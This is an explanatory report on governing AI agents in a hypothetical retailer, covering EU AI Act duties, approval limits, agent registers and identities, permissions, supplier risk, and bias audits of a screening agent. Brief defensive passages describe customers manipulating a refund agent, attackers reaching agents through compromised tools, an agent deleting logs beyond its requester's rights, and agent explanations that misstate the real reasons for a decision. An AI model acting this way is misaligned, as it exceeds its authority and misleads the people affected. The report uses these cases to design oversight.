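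| Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use where it may present a risk | Track rejections, and if they point to a risk, stop the agent and tell the vendor and the authority |
| Keep automatic logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | Arrange to export logs from the vendor's system |
| Tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them | Put a notice on the application page |
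| Inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Tell staff before using the agent for internal vacancies |

Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Other laws may add to any organisation's duties or require it to keep logs for longer.

An organisation can have formal policies but little evidence to show an inspector that it follows them. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, warns that companies offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the triggers for intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Many medium-sized companies have a log retention policy but cannot prove that it covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

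National authorities will supervise most deployers, and those that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Article 26 does not require deployers to commission an independent audit, whereas New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires one for bias.

### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this to 2 December 2027 for the areas listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for the deployers' duties. The December 2027 deadline in IBM's release is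 therefore correct for hiring, but not for every high-risk system. Among the EU executives in that survey, 41% said they were increasing investment in governance faster because of the deadline.

Under the amended law, a high-risk system that came onto the market or into service before the relevant date is subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The retailer's screening agent could therefore remain exempt for some time. But its vendor will probably replace the underlying model eventually, and it isn't obvious whether that would count as a significant change, so the retailer would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

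Some duties already apply to both agents. Companies must take measures to help their staff understand AI, although the July regulation makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Since August 2026, transparency rules have also covered AI systems that interact with people. The retailer built the refund agent itself, so it counts as both its provider and its deployer. If customers converse with the agent, the retailer generally has to ensure they know they are dealing with AI.

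### Whether older frameworks fit agents

In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on how US banks manage model risk. The new guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, so a bank's credit-scoring model may fall within it, while an agent that looks up the score and writes to the customer does not.

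The new guidance has no detailed rules for such agents, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that they remain subject to the general expectations on risk management and governance that apply to any bank. The guidance isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers. The regulators said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

The wider objection is that older frameworks assume a person reviews each output before it takes effect. That is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts letters, but it would not work for the retailer's 60 agents. If a person spent one minute on each of the agents' combined 12,000 daily actions, the reviews would take 200 hours a day, enough to occupy 25 people full-time. IMDA also regards continuous human oversight of every agent as impractical at scale.

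This criticism applies more to how companies may use the frameworks than to what the frameworks require. A company that has a person click "approve" 12,000 times a day has interpreted "human oversight" poorly. Under NIST's framework, a company can manage a risk without approving every output. Article 26 requires that competent people have authority over the system, but not that they read every decision.

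A second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the frameworks set out what to govern but not how. Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, makes this point about NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, which leave the technical implementation open on purpose. According to Koch and Wellbrock, what is missing for agents is guidance on where the software should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe action, and what evidence would let someone reconstruct a disputed one. A company can have a good policy on human approval and still run an agent whose payment tool never checks for that approval.

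### Turning a clause into a rule

The usual reply is that a company can make general duties specific. IMDA's framework offers a suitable clause. It describes an arrangement in which an agent works alone but needs approval at critical steps, such as "making a payment above a predefined amount". To apply this to the refund agent, the retailer has to decide on the amount, what counts as a payment, who approves it and which piece of software does the checking. The resulting rule might read:

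> If a refund would bring the total refunded on an order above €150, counting both money and store credit, the payment service holds it until a customer service manager approves that amount for that order. If nobody responds within two working days, the request goes to the manager's deputy. The service never approves a request automatically when time runs out.

The rule applies to the total refunded on an order because an agent could otherwise refund €400 in four payments of €100. It includes store credit so that the agent can't avoid the limit by refunding that way. The payment service checks each refund, so the limit holds even if a customer persuades the agent to ignore its instructions. If the agent handles 200 refunds a day and one in twenty exceeds the limit, managers will consider about ten requests a day.

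The retailer also needs to prove later that the rule worked. Koch and Wellbrock recommend that it record, for each payment, the identity and authority under which the agent acted, the version of the rule, the information available at the time, the proposed payment, the outcome of the check, the transaction number, and a link to the full trace of the agent's steps. An auditor could then find out who approved any €300 refund and what that person knew.

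Some duties can't become rules of this kind. Koch and Wellbrock propose four questions. Can software observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough for software to decide? Can the software intervene in time without defeating the purpose of the task? Can someone reconstruct the evidence afterwards? If the answer to the first three is yes, the company can consider enforcing the rule while the agent runs. If the answer to any of those is no but the evidence can be reconstructed, the company should rely mainly on later checks.

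The €150 limit passes easily. "Treat customers fairly" fails the second question, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Someone will have to judge fairness by examining many refunds together, and a crude automatic rule could do more harm than good.

Specific rules can go wrong too, and Koch and Wellbrock illustrate this with an imaginary purchasing agent. A check may not be attached to the action it should control, for example if the payment service applies the limit but a separate gift-card tool does not. The approval may work but leave a record that doesn't identify the approver. Or the rule may be too blunt. If the retailer recalled a dangerous €200 heater, the limit would delay every customer's refund unless someone had written an exception. The paper reports no new experiments and leaves open whether different people would answer the four questions the same way.

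Some broad duties can become tests instead of limits. Several frameworks require organisations to protect personal data, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) turns this duty into a test by measuring how often a model reveals an email address that someone has given it. It uses published results for an early version of GPT-4, which revealed the address in none of the trials when the prompt included no examples of such a disclosure, in 51% when it included one, and in 84% when it included three. The taxonomy grades this result E on a scale from A to E.

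The numbers make a vague duty much easier to discuss, but no framework supplied the thresholds for the grade. The researchers, who work at the auditing company Eticas, chose them and call them a first attempt. A company that adopts a framework also has to choose its own thresholds. Two retailers could both follow Singapore's guidance on payments, with one setting its limit at €50 and the other at €5,000. Neither limit would cover an agent that pays customers through a system nobody thought to include, so a retailer with 60 agents has to find out which of them can move money, and how.

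## Listing the agents, naming owners and setting limits

The retailer needs a list of its agents before it can learn which ones can move money. It can then make someone responsible for each agent, judge how much harm the agent could do, and decide what the agent may do without approval.

### Finding the agents

If the retailer asked its team leaders which agents the company uses, they would mention the refund agent and the screening agent, which everyone knows about. They would probably miss the one a marketing assistant set up one afternoon to answer suppliers' emails. The retailer can find such agents by checking invoices from AI companies, lists of active access keys, and records of which programs log in to its systems. It should also check the settings of software it already owns, since a vendor may have added an agent in an update.

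In EY's 2025 survey of executives, two-thirds of companies allowed employees to build or deploy AI agents in some form (Insurance Journal, 2025). Only 60% of those companies had formal, organisation-wide policies for this, so about a quarter of all the companies allowed it without such policies. Half said they did not have a high level of visibility into how employees use AI agents. Similarly, 70% of the 2,000 technology executives in IBM (2026) said that teams deploy technology faster than the IT department can track it.

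The highest figure for unapproved work comes from EY's Technology Pulse Poll, which reports that 52% of department-level AI projects run without formal approval or oversight. Atomik Research surveyed 500 leaders, all directors or above, at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees in January and February 2026. The figure is a share of projects, not companies, and it is rough because respondents had to estimate how many projects had never been submitted for approval.

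In the same poll, 70% said their company manages AI approvals centrally, but a central process evidently doesn't guarantee that teams use it. Most respondents (85%) also said their company puts speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports a likely reason teams skip approval, based on interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with 154 executives. Some organisations still use review processes designed for six-month IT programmes, and some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. AWS benefits when companies deploy AI quickly, and the interviews don't show how often teams skip approval, but the incentive to do so is easy to understand. The retailer should therefore make registration take minutes and let harmless agents start at once.

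An entry for the refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, no. 14 |
| Owner | M. Keller, head of customer service (deputy: J. Osei) |
| Purpose | Decide customers' refund requests, and nothing else |
| Origin | Own software team, using a commercial language model; current version since 3 March |
| Login | Its own account in the order and payment systems; keys expire after 30 days |
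| Can read | Complaints, orders, refund history |
| Can change | Refund status, payments, store credit |
| Text from outsiders | Yes, in every complaint |
| May do alone | Refund up to $150 in total per order (€150 for orders in euros) |
| Risk level | Medium |
| Last assessed | 10 March; again after any change to the model, instructions, tools or limit |
| Who can stop it | Owner, deputy, IT duty officer |

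With an entry like this for all 60 agents, anyone can find in a minute or two the ones that change payments. But somebody has to keep the register up to date, and a team in a hurry may not do it.

### A separate identity for each agent

The company can make registration harder to skip by connecting the register to its login systems. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys. The company should regularly compare the register with the agents that are actually running, and its systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't registered. If a team forgot to register its agent, the agent couldn't open the order database, and the team would soon notice.

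Separate keys also limit the damage from a theft. If eight of the retailer's agents shared one key to the payment system, a thief who stole it could do anything the key allowed. The retailer would have to cut off all eight agents to lock the thief out.

An agent often acts for a person, and then that person's permissions matter as well as its own. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, although the employee has no right to delete them. IMDA advises companies to record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular person. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

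These measures miss some agents. An agent that works through an employee's own browser session looks like the employee, and one that runs on an outside website may never use the retailer's login systems. The retailer will still have to check its invoices for such agents from time to time.

Large companies also have too many identities to track by hand. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports more than 80 machine identities for every human one. That count includes ordinary programs, access tokens and automated workflows, so most of them may not be agents.

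Standards for agents' identities are still at an early stage. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent can prove that it has authority for a particular action, and how to give it only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what that will be. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST lists a summary of the comments on the draft and invites more. Meanwhile, companies can create, restrict and close agents' accounts using existing standards, several of which the draft lists.

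### Naming an owner

If the refund agent pays the wrong people for a week, its owner has to explain what went wrong, even if others built it, secured it or checked its work. PwC Singapore, in a case study for IMDA, describes this division of responsibility for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use and human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the system and watch for model changes, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

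Companies seem to assign responsibility for AI more readily at board level than for individual agents. In IBM's survey in Europe and the Middle East, 98% had assigned AI risk at board level, but only 17% named the most common choice of owner for agents' failures. If each respondent named one role, the answers covered at least six roles.

That spread could exist even if every company had clear owners for its agents, because a sensible company would make the head of recruitment answer for a screening agent and the head of customer service for a refund agent. The 98% is also inconclusive, because a board responsible for AI risk in general may never have heard of either agent. There is some evidence of real doubt, though. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), a survey of more than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, security and related fields, found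 uncertainty about who is accountable when AI causes harm. A company could test its own arrangements by picking ten agents from its register and asking who answers for each.

An agent's owner also needs the power to switch it off. In EY's Technology Pulse Poll, 50% of respondents said their AI governance leaders can halt an important or revenue-earning project on their own authority if it fails the company's safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said that decision requires the board or the chief executive. If M. Keller had to wait for a board meeting to switch off the refund agent, the agent would keep making mistakes until then.

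When each team looks after its own agents, the owner is usually whoever built them, and that person may leave. Say an analyst at the retailer built an agent that reorders stock, and she leaves in June. The IT department closes her accounts, but the agent has its own account, so it keeps ordering. Nobody notices until it orders winter coats for spring. With a register, the retailer's checklist for departing staff can include finding every agent the person owns and suspending any that has no new owner within a week.

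### Assessing the risk

The owner, with help from someone outside the team, can then assess how much harm the agent could do, whether the company could undo it, what data and tools the agent can reach, and whom the agent affects. The table compares the retailer's two main agents with one that drafts product descriptions.

| Question | Product descriptions | Refunds | Job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
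| What harm could it do? | Mislead a buyer about a product | Pay people who are owed nothing, or refuse people who are owed money | Reject good candidates, perhaps mostly from one group |
| Can the company undo it? | Yes, by editing the page | Partly; it can pay a customer late but may not recover money it has paid out | Rarely, once the job has gone to someone else |
| What can it reach? | Product data; it cannot publish | Orders, addresses, payments | CVs, candidate records, outgoing email |
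| Whom does it affect? | Shoppers | Customers | Applicants, who have little say in how the retailer assesses them |
| Risk level | Low | Medium | High |

Small design choices can change how risky an agent is. IMDA points out that an agent with access to sensitive data becomes riskier if it remembers that data from one session to the next. If the screening agent kept notes on past applicants, details from one person's CV could turn up in another applicant's assessment.

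Teams that assess their own agents separately will not be consistent. The refund team might call its agent low-risk because customers complain quickly when something goes wrong, while the team behind a similar agent for supplier payments calls theirs high-risk. Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, uses a classification tree to avoid this. As Markovic describes it, teams answer whether a project involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls, so teams that give the same answers get the same controls. A team could still give a convenient answer, so someone else should review its answers.

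Guidance also differs on how much risk is acceptable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the screening agent and probably the refund agent. IMDA advises organisations to reduce the risk as far as they can and then decide for themselves whether they can tolerate the rest. The security agencies are particularly concerned with critical infrastructure and defence, and a retailer could reasonably accept more risk than a power station. But it should do so knowingly and record in the register who accepted the risk.

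### Setting what the agent may do alone

The risk level helps determine which actions need a person's approval. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The retailer can estimate how much an approval limit on refunds would save.

Assume that all 200 of the day's refunds are in dollars. Of these, 190 fall under the $150 limit and average $40, and the other ten average $900. Also assume that 2% of each group go to people who are owed nothing, and that the retailer never recovers the money.

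| Refund | Number per day | Average | Total paid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $150 | 190 | $40 | $7,600 | $152 |
| Above $150 | 10 | $900 | $9,000 | $180 |
| All | 200 | $83 | $16,600 | $332 |

A manager who has to approve the ten large refunds reviews 5% of the agent's refunds. If the manager catches every error in those ten, this prevents $180 of the $332 expected loss, or 54%. Reviewing ten refunds at random instead would prevent about $17.

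Reviewers won't catch every error, so they will prevent less than 54% of the expected loss. If they catch half the errors, they prevent $90 a day, or 27%, and the retailer still loses $242 a day. Even half may be optimistic, because only one large refund in fifty is wrong, or about one every five days at ten large refunds a day. A manager who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time and would seldom have a reason to become more careful.

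The estimate also assumes that the agent is equally reliable with large and small refunds. Perfect review would prevent 70% of the loss if 4% of the large refunds were wrong, but 37% if only 1% were wrong. The retailer needs to measure the error rate for each group separately. At ten large refunds a day, it will take 50 days to collect 500.

The retailer will still lose $152 a day on the agent's small refunds, or about $38,000 over 250 working days. It may decide that this is cheaper than checking 190 refunds a day, but somebody with the authority to accept the loss should make that decision.

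Expected loss describes an ordinary day, but losses on the worst day may be much higher. If customers discovered a phrase that made the agent pay any claim under $150, and 500 people used it to claim $149 each, the retailer would lose $74,500 without any request for approval. As a second limit, the payment service could stop unapproved refunds once they reached $10,000 in a day, comfortably above the usual $7,600. Honest customers would then have to wait until someone had investigated, but the retailer could lose no more than $10,000 to small refunds that day.

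This method does not work for the screening agent. The retailer sees almost no loss when the agent wrongly rejects an applicant, so a limit based on the company's own losses would let the agent reject any number of applicants. The retailer could instead set the limit by type of action, letting the agent pass candidates to a recruiter by itself but requiring a person to confirm each rejection. Bank of Singapore sets stricter limits on its agents that draft memos on where clients' wealth came from. According to the case study that its parent company, OCBC, gave IMDA, the agents extract, draft and check information, but make no decisions and start work only when a predefined process calls them.

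Limits can also change as the company learns more. Markovic reports that AWS advises treating a new agent like a new employee on probation, with humans approving its actions at first and giving it more freedom once it has proved reliable. A manager might approve every refund for the first two weeks, then only those above $50, and later only those above $150. If the error rate rose, the retailer would lower the limit again.

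### Permissions that accumulate

Agents also gain access for reasons that have nothing to do with reliability. For example, the refund agent might get access to gift cards in April for a promotion, then permission to change delivery addresses in June because customers keep asking about lost parcels. Each request would make sense to the team that grants it, but nobody would revoke the access afterwards. By August, a customer who manipulates the agent could have it change an address and send a gift card there, even though no one meant to allow this.

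The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a similar scenario. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses that access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why one assessment at launch is not enough.

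Written rules don't prevent this if nobody compares them with the settings in the software. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026), a proposal not yet tested in practice, attributes mismatches between the rules and the settings to different teams maintaining them on different schedules. For example, the register may still list the refund agent's limit as $150 long after someone raised it to $500 in the payment service for the Christmas rush.

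The strictest remedy is to give agents no permanent access. Kurtz and Krawiecka advocate granting access for a specific task and withdrawing it automatically when the task is done. The refund agent would receive permission to pay one customer for one order, and would lose it once the payment went through. This takes a lot of engineering, so the retailer could begin with something simpler, such as an expiry date on every permission and a quarterly check of the register against the actual settings.

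### Agents from suppliers

The retailer has less control over an agent it buys. Its recruitment team read the vendor's bias report before signing the contract, but never asked what data the agent keeps, which other companies' services it uses, or who can see its logs. Perhaps nobody thought the agent needed a risk assessment because the team had bought it rather than built it.

In IBM's survey in Europe and the Middle East, 54% of executives acknowledged gaps or limitations in how their governance covers the AI of important vendors and partners, and only 21% said they continuously monitor third-party AI risk. Some of the other 79% may check at intervals, which could be enough for a product that rarely changes, but not for the screening agent if the vendor can replace its model overnight.

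Suppliers also depend on suppliers of their own. According to TechRepublic's *IBM Report* (2026), around 90% of executives in a separate IBM study in Europe, the Middle East and Africa did not fully understand how their organisation depends on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. Full understanding is a demanding standard that few executives could meet for their other software either. Nearly three-quarters said it would be difficult to switch their main AI provider or model, which is the more practical finding. The retailer should settle its conditions before it signs, because a customer who can't easily leave has little bargaining power.

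Attackers can also reach a company through its suppliers. Digital Watch's *Shadow AI and poor governance fuel growing cyber risks, IBM warns* reports that supply chain compromise, including through outside applications and plug-ins, was the most common root cause of the AI-related breaches IBM studied. Most of the intrusions came through software that vendors host for their customers. These breaches involved various kinds of AI, but the guidance from the six agencies describes a scenario that would apply directly to the retailer. A company adds another firm's scheduling component to its customer support agent without reviewing what the component can access. An attacker takes over the component and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds. An attacker could therefore reach even a well-secured refund agent through a neighbouring agent that nobody had assessed.

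IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to ask for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of the tools it uses. For the screening agent, the retailer would also add advance notice of model changes and the right to export logs to the contract. If the vendor refuses, the retailer can look for another supplier or narrow the agent's job, for example by letting it sort applications but not send rejections.

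The retailer and vendor should also agree in their contract who pays if the agent causes serious harm, because there is no common view on this. When IBM asked executives where legal liability should lie, 20% wanted the deployer and vendor to share it proportionally, 14% would place it with the vendor, and 19% said it should follow a regulatory framework that does not yet adequately exist. A contract can divide the cost between the two companies, but it can't show whether the agent treats the retailer's applicants fairly. Neither can the vendor's bias report if it is based on other employers' applicants.

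## Testing agents for bias and making their decisions traceable

Someone has to count the outcomes for the retailer's own applicants to find out whether the screening agent treats them fairly. The retailer also needs records that explain the agent's decisions, and rejected applicants need a way to challenge those decisions.

### How a bias audit works

An auditor first chooses which decision to study. For the screening agent, the natural choice is whether to pass an applicant to a recruiter. Job offers are a worse choice because recruiters and managers also influence them.

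The auditor then chooses the groups to compare, often by sex and by race or ethnicity, and collects the outcome for every applicant over some period. Each group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advanced. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so a ratio of 1 means the two groups advance at the same rate.

In the United States, auditors compare this ratio with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, also checks whether the difference is too large to be explained by chance, according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied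 and Filtered*, notes that EU law recognises indirect discrimination but sets no such threshold.

A low ratio is a reason to look for the cause. Perhaps the retailer's job description asks for a driving licence the job doesn't require, and fewer people in one group have one. The retailer could run the agent again on the same applications without that requirement and see how much the gap shrinks. In the US, adverse impact does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal, even if the employer finds no innocent explanation, but it can be enough to start an investigation.

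### Ten small audits or one large one

Suppose 400 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to one of the retailer's departments. The agent advances 120 from group A and 21 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio is 0.70.

That ratio is below 0.8, but it depends on only 21 applicants advanced from group B. With three more, it would have been exactly 0.80. A confidence interval shows how much chance could matter. It is usually calculated from the logarithm of the ratio, which here has a standard error of √(1/120 − 1/400 + 1/21 − 1/100), or about 0.21. This gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.47 to 1.05, so group B could be at a severe disadvantage or at none. The department's score of 1.79 is also below the 1.96 required by the significance test that Bommasani and colleagues describe.

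Suppose nine other departments have the same figures. If each department audits its own use of the agent, each will get an inconclusive result and may reasonably do nothing. With common records, an auditor could combine their figures and find that the agent advanced 1,200 of 4,000 applicants from group A and 210 of 1,000 from group B. The ratio is still 0.70, but the interval narrows to about 0.62 to 0.80 and the test score rises to 5.7, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

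In real departments the ratios would vary, with some near 1 and others near 0.5, which would make the pattern even harder to notice from inside any one department. Combining their records also requires common rules. If some departments count applicants who withdrew and others don't, or if some never ask about ethnicity, the auditor can't simply add up the figures.

Adding up results across departments can also mislead if the departments differ in who applies or how many people they accept. In the next example, the agent treats both groups identically in each department.

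| Department | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 90 of 400 (22.5%) | 0.47 |

The combined ratio looks very bad only because most of group B applied to the department that accepts few people. An auditor can avoid this mistake by first comparing the groups within each department, then averaging the results with more weight for larger departments.

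An average can also hide bias. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Sarah Bana's example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. The average looks balanced, but finance applicants from that group have a real complaint.

Bana and her colleagues found roughly this pattern in real data. They studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a separate model for each kind of job used the results to recommend them or not. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes comfortably. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough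 data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. (Dunham gives this as a share of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 31%.)

The researchers also corrected for false alarms. If an auditor tests ten unbiased departments and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Without this correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

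These models were not agents or language models, and about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the analysis. The study is still strong evidence against relying on a vendor's overall ratio, as the retailer's recruitment team did when it filed the bias report. Bana told Dunham that the legal exposure lies with the hiring company. Vendors may share that exposure, though this wouldn't release the retailer. The judge in a lawsuit against the software company Workday has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer.

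### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not account for whether people are qualified. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes another measure, the equal opportunity difference, which compares how often qualified people from each group advance. The two measures can conflict.

In the retailer's first department, suppose 160 of the 400 applicants from group A meet the requirements and 28 of the 100 from group B do. If the agent advances three-quarters of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, it advances 120 and 21 people, as before. The impact ratio is 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold, but the equal opportunity difference is zero. To raise the ratio to 0.80, the retailer would need to advance three more people from group B, either by advancing a higher share of qualified applicants from group B than from group A or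 by advancing some people who don't meet the requirements.

The choice of measure depends partly on how far the retailer trusts its definition of "qualified". If it counts the unnecessary driving licence as a qualification, the equal opportunity difference will not show the resulting exclusions as unfair. The retailer also rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

Comparing groups also doesn't show whether the same individuals are rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten pymetrics positions received no recommendation from any of them, more than expected if the decisions were independent. To see whether applying elsewhere would have helped, they ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a simulation with more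 realistic choices of jobs, people needed about 25 applications to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Likewise, if all ten of the retailer's departments use one screening agent, someone with an unusual CV may have fewer real chances than ten applications suggest.

### Where bias can enter an agent's work

A single ratio for the final decision doesn't show where a disparity began. Galdón-Clavell, who works at the auditing company Eticas, examined where disparities began in a hiring service run by Barcelona's economic development agency. Analysts there turn an employer's vacancy into search terms, search a vendor's platform, review the profiles it returns and send the employer a shortlist. A recruiting agent could take over most of these steps, although the service itself isn't an agent. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of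 candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

Overall, men and women had almost the same outcomes. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's impact ratio at the shortlisting stage was 0.79, and Galdón-Clavell reports a ratio of 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55. The records included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. An impact ratio cannot reveal their absence, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

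The agency could not trace these gaps to their causes. It had no record of the search terms, the candidates the platform left out, or why analysts chose one person over another, and the vendor did not disclose how the platform ranks people. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so differences in qualifications could explain some of the gaps.

Good commercial results would not rule out such gaps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes a live test in which a search tool raised a measure of clicks and conversions by 17%. The review treats the increase as evidence of how people used the marketplace, not of better hiring.

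An agent also works through many stages, which may vary from run to run. The retailer's screening agent might search online for some applicants' former employers but not others'. It might ask one applicant for a missing certificate and reject another who left out the same document. Or it might rank everyone fairly but write a lukewarm summary of one applicant that puts the recruiter off. Small effects multiply across stages. If group B's pass rate is 10% lower than group A's at each of three stages, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.90 at each stage but 0.73 for the whole process.

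Experimenters can isolate one possible cause by varying only one detail between otherwise identical candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did this with language models that anyone can download. The researchers told each model to act as a professional recruiter and judge how well a job suited a candidate. The profiles listed the same qualifications and differed only in gender or in race. In a second version, the model played a job seeker with a specified identity. The recruiter version is more like a job site recommending vacancies than a company screening applicants, so its results may not apply to the retailer's agent.

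Bias can also appear in what a model writes. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared language models' summaries of résumés under names associated with different groups, and scored the wording for "agency", roughly how far it presents someone as active and in charge. In one example from GPT-4o-mini, the summary for a candidate from one group scored 0.97, while the summary for a candidate from a second group scored 0.06. In an example from Llama with the same two groups, the second group's candidate had the higher score, 0.90 compared with 0.08.

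These examples come from pairs chosen for their large differences, so they don't show how often such gaps occur. The scoring may also be unreliable, since the Llama summary that scored 0.08 mentions the candidate's ability to "direct staff". But the examples suggest what a recruiter would have to look for, because a summary can favour someone without containing a false statement or a numerical score.

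The retailer could run its own paired test. Suppose it submits 500 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, and the agent makes the same decision for both in 470 pairs. In the other 30, the agent favours the name from group A 22 times and the name from group B eight times. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The retailer would have good reason to remove names before the agent reads an application.

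But removing names may not be enough. The games that pymetrics used contained no names or overt demographic information, and the software still produced adverse impact. A paired test that changes only names would not have detected this. The retailer therefore needs the impact ratio to measure outcomes for real applicants and the paired test to check one possible cause.

If the vendor replaces the agent's model, the old audit describes a system that is no longer in use. The retailer can repeat the paired test on the same 1,000 applications before it accepts the new version, but it can't calculate a new impact ratio until enough real people have applied. Results can also shift without an update, when the applicants or the system's users change. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. In either case, an annual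 audit could miss several months of unfair decisions.

### Notices, logs and appeals

An audit may show that an agent disadvantages a group, but a rejected applicant wants to know why the agent rejected her. People need to know that the company used an agent, the company needs a log from which it can reconstruct the decision, and someone needs the power to change the decision.

Some laws require parts of this. Cunningham and Witt (2026), of the law firm Nelson Mullins, report that since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to give notice of certain uses of AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in those decisions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that involve high-risk systems. The deployer has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

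The retailer's notice might read:

> We use an AI agent to compare your application with the job description. It considers your work experience, qualifications and languages. A recruiter confirms every rejection. If we reject you, you have 30 days to ask for the main reasons and for a second recruiter to read your application, by writing to hiring-review@retailer.example.

The retailer can keep these promises only if it logs the right information. The gaps in Barcelona suggest much of what the log should contain.

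| What the log records | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|
| The application and job description as the agent received them | Whether a file failed to load or a requirement was out of date |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Whether the last audit still applies |
| Every search and tool call, with the results | Whether the agent looked for the same things for everyone |
| Candidates the agent excluded or ranked low | Whether a search removed one group before any comparison |
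| The agent's summary and recommendation | Whether its wording favoured someone |
| The recruiter's decision, and the time spent on it | Whether a person really considered the case |
| The message to the applicant | Whether the stated reason matches the record |

These logs hold sensitive information, so the retailer should limit who can read them. It should also store answers about race and sex separately, where neither the agent nor the recruiters can see them. An auditor can link the two sets of records later.

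The agent's own explanation for rejecting someone may not describe what produced the decision, because it is more text from the same model. Asking for an explanation and saving it would be much easier, but the agent might cite "insufficient retail experience" when the log shows that it advanced a dozen people with less. In the paired test, the agent might change its decision when the name changes, yet cite only qualifications both times.

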